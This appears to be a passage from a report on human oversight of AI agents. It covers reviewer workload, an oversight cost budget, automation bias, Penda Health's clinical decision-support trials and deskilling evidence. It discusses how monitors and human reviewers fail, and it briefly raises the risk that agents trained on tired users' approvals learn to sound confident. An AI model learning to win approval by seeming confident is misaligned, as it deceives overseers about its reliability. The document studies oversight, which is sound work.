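An agent that makes a request every 10 minutes and takes 2 minutes of a person's attention each time has a fan-out of 5. At 70% utilisation, one person can supervise 3.5 such agents, so 40 agents need 11.4 reviewers, as before. To raise fan-out, a deployer can have agents ask less often or make each request quicker to judge.

In practice, one person can often oversee fewer agents than the equation suggests. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argued that predictions for drones must include the time drones spend waiting for their operator. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, divide this waiting time into the time the operator needs to solve the problem, the time a drone waits while the operator deals with others, and the time the operator takes to respond to a new situation. Operators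 are likely to take longer to respond to an agent that has worked alone for an hour. If reviewers need an extra minute per request to work out what the agent has been doing, the company with 40 agents needs 18 people on duty instead of 12.

Averages also don't show what happens when two things go wrong at once. In *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, five of six operators violated airspace rules when they managed more than one ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone. They struggled to handle simultaneous errors and missed other problems while dealing with one. Six operators are too few to give a reliable rate, but any reviewer with several agents could face the same difficulty.

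Waymo's driverless taxis seem to need far fewer people per machine, but those people don't watch the cars continuously. The company's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer questions that the cars send, and the car can reject the answer. Seventy people have 4,200 minutes an hour between them, which is 1.4 minutes per car. If they were busy 70% of the time and took two minutes per question, each car could ask about once every two hours.

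In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports that all seven self-driving car companies it questioned refused to say how often their remote staff step in. It also describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A high number of cars per assistant is therefore weak evidence that the assistants give good answers.

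Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to commentary republished by Human Progress, and have since relaxed the rule. An organisation deploying AI agents can't usefully copy that ratio or Waymo's without knowing how often its agents will request help and how long a person needs to answer well. Waymo's ratio also depends on cars detecting when they need help. An AI agent about to delete the wrong folder may not detect the mistake, and so may not request help.

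### The load on people who supervise AI

Evidence about the people who do this work is recent and comes mostly from surveys. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, surveyed 1,488 American workers for the consulting firm BCG. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing more of it than they could handle, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The people most at risk were using several AI tools or overseeing several agents. The rate was 18% among software engineers and about 9% among managers and leaders, according to ITPro.

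Workers whose AI tasks needed a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). However, the high-oversight tasks included reading and interpreting chatbot-written text, while an agent doing administrative tasks was an example of work needing less oversight. The percentages therefore don't measure the strain of approving an agent's actions. People who already felt overloaded may also have judged their AI work to be more demanding, and a single survey can't separate that from the effect of the work itself.

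If supervising AI wears people out, staff turnover will add to the deployer's costs. Among workers who reported brain fry, 34% intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others. Workers whose managers gave them training and support reported less brain fry.

Software companies have firmer data because their systems record when each piece of work arrives and when someone looks at it. Developers submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that usually need a colleague's approval. LinearB, which sells tools for managing software teams, analysed 8.1 million of them. Pull requests from agents waited 1,055 minutes (nearly 18 hours) for a reviewer, compared with 201 minutes (just over three hours) for those written without AI, according to a summary by Larridin.

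Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites similar findings from Faros AI, another vendor, which tracked 22,000 developers. When their teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median review took more than five times as long. Both vendors have an interest in describing review as a problem, and teams that adopt AI heavily may change in other ways at the same time.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. That increase is modest, but the amount of code to review also matters. In LinearB's data, pull requests that people wrote with AI help were 2.6 times as large as those written without it.

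Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects accepted agents' pull requests faster than people's in every month it studied. They also reviewed fewer of the agents' pull requests, although this was improving. Among projects that sometimes skip review, 69% of agents' changes to tests were merged without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the figure was 8% to 14%, whatever the type.

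These findings can both be right, because they cover different projects and a change that nobody reviews doesn't wait for a reviewer. When reviewers are short of time, some work waits in a queue and some goes through unchecked, as Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts. Skipping review of low-risk changes may be sensible, and the gap between tests and bug fixes suggests that projects choose partly by risk. But a deployer that measures only approval speed could mistake skipped reviews for efficiency.

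### A budget for one deployment

The company with 40 agents can use these formulas to estimate the yearly cost of oversight. All the inputs in the table are assumptions that a real deployer would replace with its own figures. Each reviewer works about 1,750 hours a year after holidays and illness. Keeping 2 people on duty therefore takes 10 employees, instead of the 8 calculated earlier, and keeping 12 on duty takes 60.

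| Cost | Assumption | People review one request in ten | People review every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 2 or 12 on duty at all hours, $50 an hour each | $876,000 | $5,256,000 |
| Training | 40 hours a year per reviewer, $50 an hour | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Alert maintenance | 300 hours of an engineer's time, $100 an hour | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Testing the reviewers | 200 hours of staff time, $100 an hour | $20,000 | $20,000 |
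| Slower work | $5 for each hour an agent spends waiting | $42,000 | $363,000 |
| Total | | $988,000 | $5,789,000 |

The 300 hours a year for alert maintenance match the rate at the children's hospital in Atlanta, where staff spent 74 hours over three months reducing nurses' alerts. The cost of slower work covers both the time a review takes and the average wait before it.

Reviewers' time makes up almost 90% of the smaller budget, while training and testing together make up 4%. If a harmful action costs the company $10,000 on average, doubling spending on both would pay for itself if it prevented four more harmful actions a year. Training and testing are therefore the wrong items to cut, provided they improve the catch rate at all.

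A deployment is worthwhile only if

benefit > oversight cost + expected remaining harm

The expected remaining harm is the number of harmful actions the agents attempt in a year, times the share that nobody stops, times the average loss from each. Suppose the 40 agents bring in $4 million a year after their running costs, and attempt 500 harmful actions that would each cost $10,000. With no oversight, the harm comes to $5 million and the company loses $1 million a year. Reviewing every request costs $5.8 million, so the company would lose money even if its reviewers caught every harmful action.

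Suppose the filter sends 90% of the harmful actions to human reviewers, who check one request in ten. The company breaks even if they stop about 44% of the harmful actions they see. If they stop 60%, about the rate in Yan's experiment with the simulated assistant, the remaining harm is $2.3 million and the company saves about $0.7 million overall compared with having no reviewers. If they stop only 13.6%, like Anthropic's paid testers, they cost $1.4 million more than the harm they prevent.

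The 60% figure is probably too optimistic for this company. Only about one in 470 of the requests sent to reviewers would be harmful, so each reviewer would see one roughly every 39 hours on duty, or about once a week. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the requests deserved a refusal. The company can't know whether its reviewers fall above or below 44% until it tests them, so the $20,000 for testing may be the most useful spending in the budget.

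### Cheaper ways to reduce the harm

The company could often do better by giving the agents fewer ways to cause harm. Suppose a fifth of the harmful actions involve a permission the agents rarely need, such as the ability to change a supplier's bank details. Withdrawing it reduces expected harm by $1 million a year. An employee then has to make those changes by hand, which costs little if they are rare.

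Making actions reversible can save even more. If backups and delayed payments let the company undo half of the harmful actions at a cost of $1,000 each, the expected harm falls from $5 million to $2.75 million. Before the cost of the backups, the company would come out $1.25 million ahead with no reviewers at all, compared with $0.7 million with reviewers who catch 60%. This approach also doesn't depend on reviewers staying alert, but someone still has to notice the harm before the backup expires or the payment leaves.

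Reviewers can still be worth adding after that, but they have less harm left to prevent, so they would have to stop about 40% of the harmful actions they see to cover their own cost, compared with 22% before. A deployer should therefore work out its permissions and backups before deciding how many people to hire.

The company can also save money on reviewers by letting overnight requests wait until morning. Four people on an eight-hour day shift, seven days a week, could clear all 576 daily requests while busy 60% of the time. They would cost $584,000 a year instead of $876,000. This works only if agents can set a risky action aside at night and work on something else, and if nothing urgent comes up before morning.

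Running fewer agents reduces the benefit along with the harm. With 20 agents, one reviewer on duty would be enough, but if the benefit and the harm both halved, the company's gain with reviewers who catch 60% would drop from $0.7 million to about $0.3 million. Cutting agents pays only if the company can identify the ones that do the least valuable or most dangerous work.

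## Training, coaching and the loss of skill

The budget for the company with 40 agents includes 40 hours of training a year for each reviewer. How to use those hours depends on why reviewers let errors through. A clerk who checks supplier payments prepared by an agent, for example, may not know that the agent tends to accept emailed changes to bank details. A lesson on the agent's weak points would help. If she already knows them but habitually clicks past the monitor's warnings, she needs coaching instead. If, after two years of approving the agent's work, she can no longer tell a suspicious invoice from an ordinary one, she needs practice at reading invoices, which neither a lesson nor coaching can replace.

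Researchers have studied all of these problems, mostly in doctors and hardly ever in people who oversee agents.

### Teaching people where a system goes wrong

Telling people about automation bias is the obvious way to reduce it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

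The doctors offered flawed suggestions scored 73% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The suggestions contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the doctors probably lost about 28 points on each of those. Looking at the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

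So a 20-hour course doesn't remove automation bias. The course may still reduce the bias, but the trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained doctors for comparison. The trial's registration, Akhtar (2025), *Trust or Verify?*, confirms that every participant was to take the course first.

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who had seen an automated aid fail during training checked its later advice more carefully than people who had only heard that it might fail. But they still trusted it too much at times. *Next Generation Aircraft and the possible risks for Maintenance* (2017), a report on aircraft mechanics by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, describes this experiment. It also cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who concluded that neither training nor instruction can prevent automation bias.

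This gives deployers a reason to replace some slides with practice on real failures. The clerk could work through twenty past payments, including three that the agent got wrong, and then find out which errors she missed. General courses also tend to leave out local quirks, as the helicopter engineers' course left out the zooming quirk.

The company can overdo this exercise. NLR warns that seeing an automated system fail can damage people's trust in it for a long time, even if failures are rare. A clerk who trusts nothing the agent does will hold up hundreds of good payments, so she also needs to know how often it is right. In another experiment that NLR cites, feedback on an aid's accuracy made people less likely to reject it when it was useful. The company will have to repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model, because the new one may fail in different places.

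### Red warnings at Penda Health

The problem was different at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where staff often did nothing about the software's warnings, most of which were sound.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship and treats everything from coughs to chest pain. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o model to check the officer's notes during the visit. It runs whenever the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means it found no problems. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, and the officer can open the alert or ignore it. A red warning pops up for critical safety problems, and the officer must acknowledge it before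 continuing but can leave the record unchanged.

One officer, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR that she was treating a four-month-old boy for what seemed to be a cold when the software gave a yellow warning to check his heart (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). She heard a whoosh that could mean a heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it.

Penda had designed the tool to limit alert fatigue. An earlier version worked only when officers asked for advice, and they used it in about 60% of visits. The new version checked every visit but interrupted only for red warnings, and Penda had adjusted the thresholds after testing them with staff.

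At the end of January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. It ran silently for the other half, so that managers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received. The managers tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that at least one part of the record was still red at its last check. At first this was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were making almost no difference.

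Managers first reviewed the red warnings and found that most were good. From March they told each officer what share of his or her visits were left in red and how the officer ranked against colleagues. Many officers were surprised. A respected colleague at each clinic gave weekly coaching. At training sessions, staff discussed real cases where acting on a red warning had improved a patient's care. Managers also publicly recognised the people and clinics that used the tool well.

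The coaches also found that some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when it was awkward to act on a warning about the prescription. Penda asked the officers to write their notes during the visit instead.

By the end of the study in April, officers with the tool left about 20% of visits in red. The figure for officers without it stayed at about 40%, so a change in the patients can't explain the drop.

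But repairs to the software might explain part of it. When managers watched officers work in February, they found that warnings were arriving late because the system slowed down under heavy use. Engineers then cut the average delay to under three seconds. Early on, some red warnings may not have appeared at all, a problem coaching couldn't fix. During that period, an infant with low oxygen died after the software had produced several red warnings, including advice to give oxygen. Penda couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen them.

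The coaching also did not work for some of the officers who needed it most. By the end, the best tenth of officers left no visits in red, but those who ignored the most warnings had begun to get worse again. Korom and colleagues suspect that these officers were generally disengaged.

### Better records, and perhaps better care

Korom and colleagues used data from 39,849 visits to test whether the tool reduced mistakes. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, after coaching began, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the physicians still found a treatment error in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

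In February, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, small enough that they could be due to chance. So coaching may have helped, but the margins of error for the two periods overlap. The reduction in errors about which tests to order was, if anything, slightly smaller after coaching began (10%, compared with 14% before).

The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. Two physicians grading the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, chose the physicians and helped to analyse the results. When Penda phoned patients about a week after their visits, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the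 others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

Acting on warnings also seemed to take time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. If each of Penda's 400,000 visits a year took 3.4 minutes longer, the clinics would need about 13 more full-time clinicians, each working 1,750 hours a year.

One result on deskilling is more encouraging. The share of visits in which the software's first check found a critical problem fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and didn't fall among the others. The clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the software flagged them, though they may also have learned to write notes in a way that the software is less likely to flag.

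### The randomised trial

Four days after that study ended, another team began a stricter trial at Penda, which tested whether the tool helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues describe it in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, 2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool between April and July 2025, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

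The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. Adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't show a benefit.

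NPR described this result as a 23% decrease that wasn't statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjustment. In the unadjusted data, slightly more treatments failed in the group with the tool. The adjustment is reasonable because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

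The trial could have missed a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that comments on notes. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The tool again improved the records. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits gave better ratings to the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes of officers who had it. But the trial found no clear difference in several decisions, such as whether officers used antibiotics correctly for fever, treated newly diagnosed high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Some of these groups were small, so the trial may have missed some effects. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more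 than the 4 cents that the model cost to run. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may be avoidable.

The panel also looked at 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from officers who had followed some or all of it. A deployer that counts only dismissed warnings would miss most of the unjustified responses.

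### How much credit the coaching deserves

Coaching may not explain why the earlier study had better results, even though the trial added no incentives to use the tool. The two studies measured different things, and patients in the earlier one didn't report feeling significantly better either. Many clinical officers must also have taken part in both studies, because Penda employs only a little over 100. Some of those without the tool in the trial had probably used it, and been coached, a few weeks earlier. If they kept what they had learned, the trial would have underestimated the tool's effect.

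Coaching and software repairs together roughly halved the share of visits left in red. Nobody has tested the coaching without the repairs, or shown that the coaching made patients healthier. A company with twenty overseers could test coaching better than Penda did by coaching ten of them for a month and comparing how the two groups respond to the same warnings.

A company that wants to copy Penda should also check that its warnings are good before it presses staff to act on them, as Penda did. In a hospital where 7% of alerts are relevant, the same pressure would mostly make doctors act on false alarms. Ranking people by a number that the software produces is also risky, because an officer can sometimes turn a red warning green by rewording a note.

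At Penda, the software checked a person's work, which is the reverse of a person overseeing an agent. The results therefore suggest that coaching can help overseers respond to a monitor's warnings. They don't show that it helps anyone find an error no monitor has flagged, which takes skill at the underlying job.

### Whether experts lose their skill

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how much that skill can help. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 20% correctly, and even the most experienced only 46%.

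If working with AI erodes this kind of expertise, oversight will get worse the longer it goes on. The best-known evidence that it does comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not on others.

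Budzyń and colleagues compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the work, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

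This doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The later patients were also slightly younger, and more of them were men. For more than a third of patients, the records didn't give the reason for the examination. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

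The doctors also found just as many advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, as before. They had 28 years of experience on average, so it would be strange if they forgot how to recognise a growth within about three months, especially when they still worked without AI on many of those days. A change of habit seems more likely. Doctors who are used to waiting for a box on the screen may search less carefully when no box can appear. The effect on patients is the same either way, but a bad habit may be easier to correct than a lost skill.

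A later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such drop. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped. After adjustment, neither group was clearly better or worse than at the start.

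The Norwegian study was planned in advance and followed the same doctors for longer, so it deserves more weight, but it didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mostly missed small growths, as the steady number of advanced adenomas suggests, the Norwegian measure might not have picked up the same problem. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

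There is a similar worry about aircraft mechanics, with less data behind it. The newest aircraft diagnose many of their own faults and propose the repair. Some of the 43 maintenance instructors in NLR's workshops feared that mechanics would lose the ability to trace a fault themselves, or never gain it. NLR also interviewed 12 mechanics who had moved from older aircraft to the Boeing 787 or the NH90 helicopter. They generally trusted the automated advice and had learned that they should "never think they know better than the system." But they said the system sometimes offers the wrong solution when several things happen at once. NLR didn't measure anyone's skill, so this is evidence only of what experienced people fear.

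### People who never learn the skill

There is stronger evidence that people learn less when AI does a new task for them. In a trial by Shen and Tamkin that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned to use an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, which could be chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz immediately afterwards, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). Two other accounts, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), give the quiz gap as 17%, which would be less than 17 points. They agree that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The result runs against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes it more credible.

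Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who handed over most of the work averaged below 40%, while five who asked follow-up questions and requested explanations averaged above 65%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions might have done well anyway.

Larger studies show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cites trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but made people do worse once it was removed, mainly those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. In contrast, it also cites an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which those with access to an assistant later scored higher without it. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, and the people who gained most had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

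*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.4 a minute without it, compared with 3.9 for people who hadn't asked. Weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask, so the difference alone is weak evidence that AI help reduces skill.

Training with AI may even help beginners learn colonoscopy. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, but they studied only six people.

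These studies matter most to deployers when they hire. Someone who has always had an agent write their code may never have learned enough to review it, and a refresher course can't restore a skill they never had. *Vibe Coding* warns that companies that stop hiring junior programmers will run out of senior ones in five to ten years, just as they need more people who can check AI's work. This is a forecast, and better models could change how many reviewers companies need. But a company can avoid the problem by having new staff do the work themselves for some months before they approve an agent's version.

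### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues make the broader claim that "oversight degrades the overseer." Extending Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, they argue that a person who approves an agent's work gets less practice at doing that work, thinks less critically and so misses more errors. They add that the damage could spread to the model. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents may learn to sound confident. They present this last step as a risk, not an observed effect.

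Parts of the claim are well supported. The vigilance experiments Bainbridge cited showed that attention fades during long stretches of monitoring, and Anthropic's paid testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. People who hand over a task while learning it also tend to learn less. Whether established experts lose their skill is much less certain, because the two best studies disagree.

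No one has tested the central claim directly by measuring how many errors people catch when they start overseeing agents and again a year later. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research on people using AI, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The weaker connectivity may be a warning sign, but it doesn't show that those people would miss a bad payment.

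Evidence from actual users is mixed. Some practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful over time, but experienced users of Claude Code interrupt the agent more often than new users.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is persuasive, but it also suggests that the harm depends on how much of the work the person still does. Penda's clinicians examined the patient and chose a treatment before the software commented, and they seemed to improve. A clerk who sees only finished payments gets no such practice. Their claim is therefore plausible for overseers who have stopped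 doing the underlying job, but too strong as a general rule about working with AI.

### Practice, rotation and breaks

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the task without AI. The best support for this comes from research on how skills fade with disuse. NLR cites experiments by Kluge and Frank, who found that refresher sessions reduce the loss and sometimes prevent it. Practising the task worked better than rehearsing it mentally, though mental rehearsal also helps and is cheaper.

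The Polish study is a reason for caution, because its doctors had regular days without AI and still found fewer adenomas on those days. Perhaps the days without AI didn't protect their skill, or perhaps the drop had another cause. Working without AI is also a poor way to practise if nobody tells you what you missed, and a doctor who overlooks a small growth will usually never know. The clerk would learn more from judging a batch of old invoices and then seeing which ones turned out to be fraudulent.

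Giving each of the company's ten reviewers one day of practice a month would cost about $48,000 a year, more than twice its training budget. The company could recover some of that cost by having reviewers practise on real work. It would be wise to start with the tasks that people will have to take over if the agent fails, because skill at those tasks is worth keeping even if it doesn't raise the catch rate.

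Rotation can mean moving people between different tasks, or between doing a task with AI and without it. The Polish doctors did something close to the second, and the results were discouraging. Mitchell and colleagues don't test either kind of rotation with people who oversee agents. Moving between tasks could relieve boredom, but each person who takes over has to work out what the agent has been doing. The company should therefore rotate people between jobs or at the end of a batch, not halfway through an agent's run.

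Breaks have a clearer purpose, because they counter fading attention. They cost little, and a company should provide them for the reviewers' sake anyway. But breaks can only restore reviewers to their starting level, and Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even before they got tired.

Another of Mitchell and colleagues' proposals may do more for skill, because it builds practice into the job. The overseer records her own recommendation before seeing the agent's. If a supplier's bank details have changed, for example, the clerk looks at the email and the supplier's history and writes down whether she would pay before seeing what the agent proposes. If she disagrees with the agent, she will notice before accepting its answer. Nobody has tested this on people who oversee agents. It also takes longer than clicking "approve", so the company could use it only for the few decisions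 where a mistake would be expensive.

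## Who has the authority, time and duty to stop an agent

A clerk who has judged a supplier payment for herself and disagrees with the agent that prepared it may have no way to stop it beyond typing a comment. She may also be discouraged from stopping it, because her manager tracks how many payments she clears each day or gives her a bonus when suppliers are paid on time. Nobody asks her to explain an approval, but if she holds a payment that turns out to be genuine, she will have to explain the delay to an annoyed supplier.

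A clerk who correctly spots a problem with a payment may still approve it if she lacks the authority, time or duty to stop the agent. The log will record only her approval, so her employer may conclude that she missed the problem and send her for training.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that overseers are effective only if they meet four conditions, each of which suggests a rule for designing the clerk's job.

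The overseer needs causal power, meaning that her actions can change what happens. Someone who can only watch lacks it, and so does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or objections that colleagues ignore by default. Even a real option may not be available for long enough to use. The employer should therefore give the overseer a control that works without anyone else's agreement, and delay the action long enough for her to use it. The clerk, for example, needs a button that holds the payment and enough time to press it before the bank transfer goes through.

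Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. This includes knowing what the agent is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would do. Employers can easily overlook the last of these. If the clerk thinks her button stops all 300 of tonight's payments, she will hesitate to press it over one odd bank account. Her screen should show the supplier's old and new details, the email that prompted the change, and exactly what a hold would affect.

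Self-control means that an overseer can decide on an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where the work may be so dull that a normal person can't help daydreaming. The employer therefore has to change the job, for instance by mixing reviews with other work and letting people hand over when their attention fades. In a study by Faas and colleagues, people who checked AI-graded tests also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for and to share experiences with other overseers.

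Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce risk while giving other interests their due weight. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must oversee hiring software for fairness and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the manager can correct an unfair result only by inviting people who look weaker on paper. An employer should keep overseers' pay and targets independent of how much the agent gets done. This is difficult with coding agents, because the user who wants the job finished is usually also the overseer. A company can at least send the riskiest actions, such as deleting a live database, to a colleague who has no deadline.

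This list of conditions is more a definition than a tested theory. It can't predict what share of errors overseers will catch, because whenever one misses an error, someone can say afterwards that she didn't know enough. It is more useful for working out what to fix since, for example, training won't help a clerk whose hold button does nothing.

### When approving is the safer choice

A clerk and her employer can disagree about how suspicious a payment must look before it is worth holding, even if they agree on the facts. Let q be the chance that the payment is fraudulent, L the loss from paying a fraudster, and D the cost of delaying a genuine payment. Holding the payment is worthwhile when q × L is greater than (1 − q) × D, which happens when q is above

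q* = D / (D + L)

If a fraud costs the company $10,000 and a delay costs $100, the company should want the clerk to hold any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being fraudulent.

If the clerk expects a mistaken hold to get her into half as much trouble as a missed fraud, her q* is 33%. She will then approve a payment she thinks has a 20% chance of being fraudulent. That approval costs the company $2,000 on average, while a hold would have cost $80.

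Breaks and training wouldn't change this decision. Making good-faith holds almost free of blame would be better than punishing missed frauds more harshly, because harsher punishment gives people a reason to hide mistakes, as aircraft engineers did when they quietly corrected colleagues' errors. For the clerk's threshold to match the company's, a mistaken hold has to cause her only a hundredth as much trouble as a missed fraud.

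Some employers make refusing harder instead. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval before staff can override a risk-scoring tool, and suggests that researchers test whether this helps. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may let a bad result stand if they can't easily explain what is wrong with it. The paperwork could deter sound refusals as well as careless ones. A company can reduce the difference in effort by asking clerks for the same one-line reason whether they approve or refuse, at least for large payments.

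### Who takes the blame

An employer can use an overseer with no real power as someone to blame. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that they share two flaws. First, most evidence suggests that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. Second, the promise of a human check makes officials and the public more comfortable with flawed systems, and shifts responsibility from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it.

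Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm for its objectivity and precision. When critics raised concerns, the service described the same algorithm as a "second opinion" that staff had to review. A company does something similar when it advertises an agent's autonomy while assuring customers that a person checks its work.

In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the software blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, even though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use such a system. He is right that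 disciplining two officers does not make the system more reliable. The officers deserve more blame if they knew the 96% figure, because it would have given them every reason to look for other evidence.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after studying several well-known accidents and their media coverage. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

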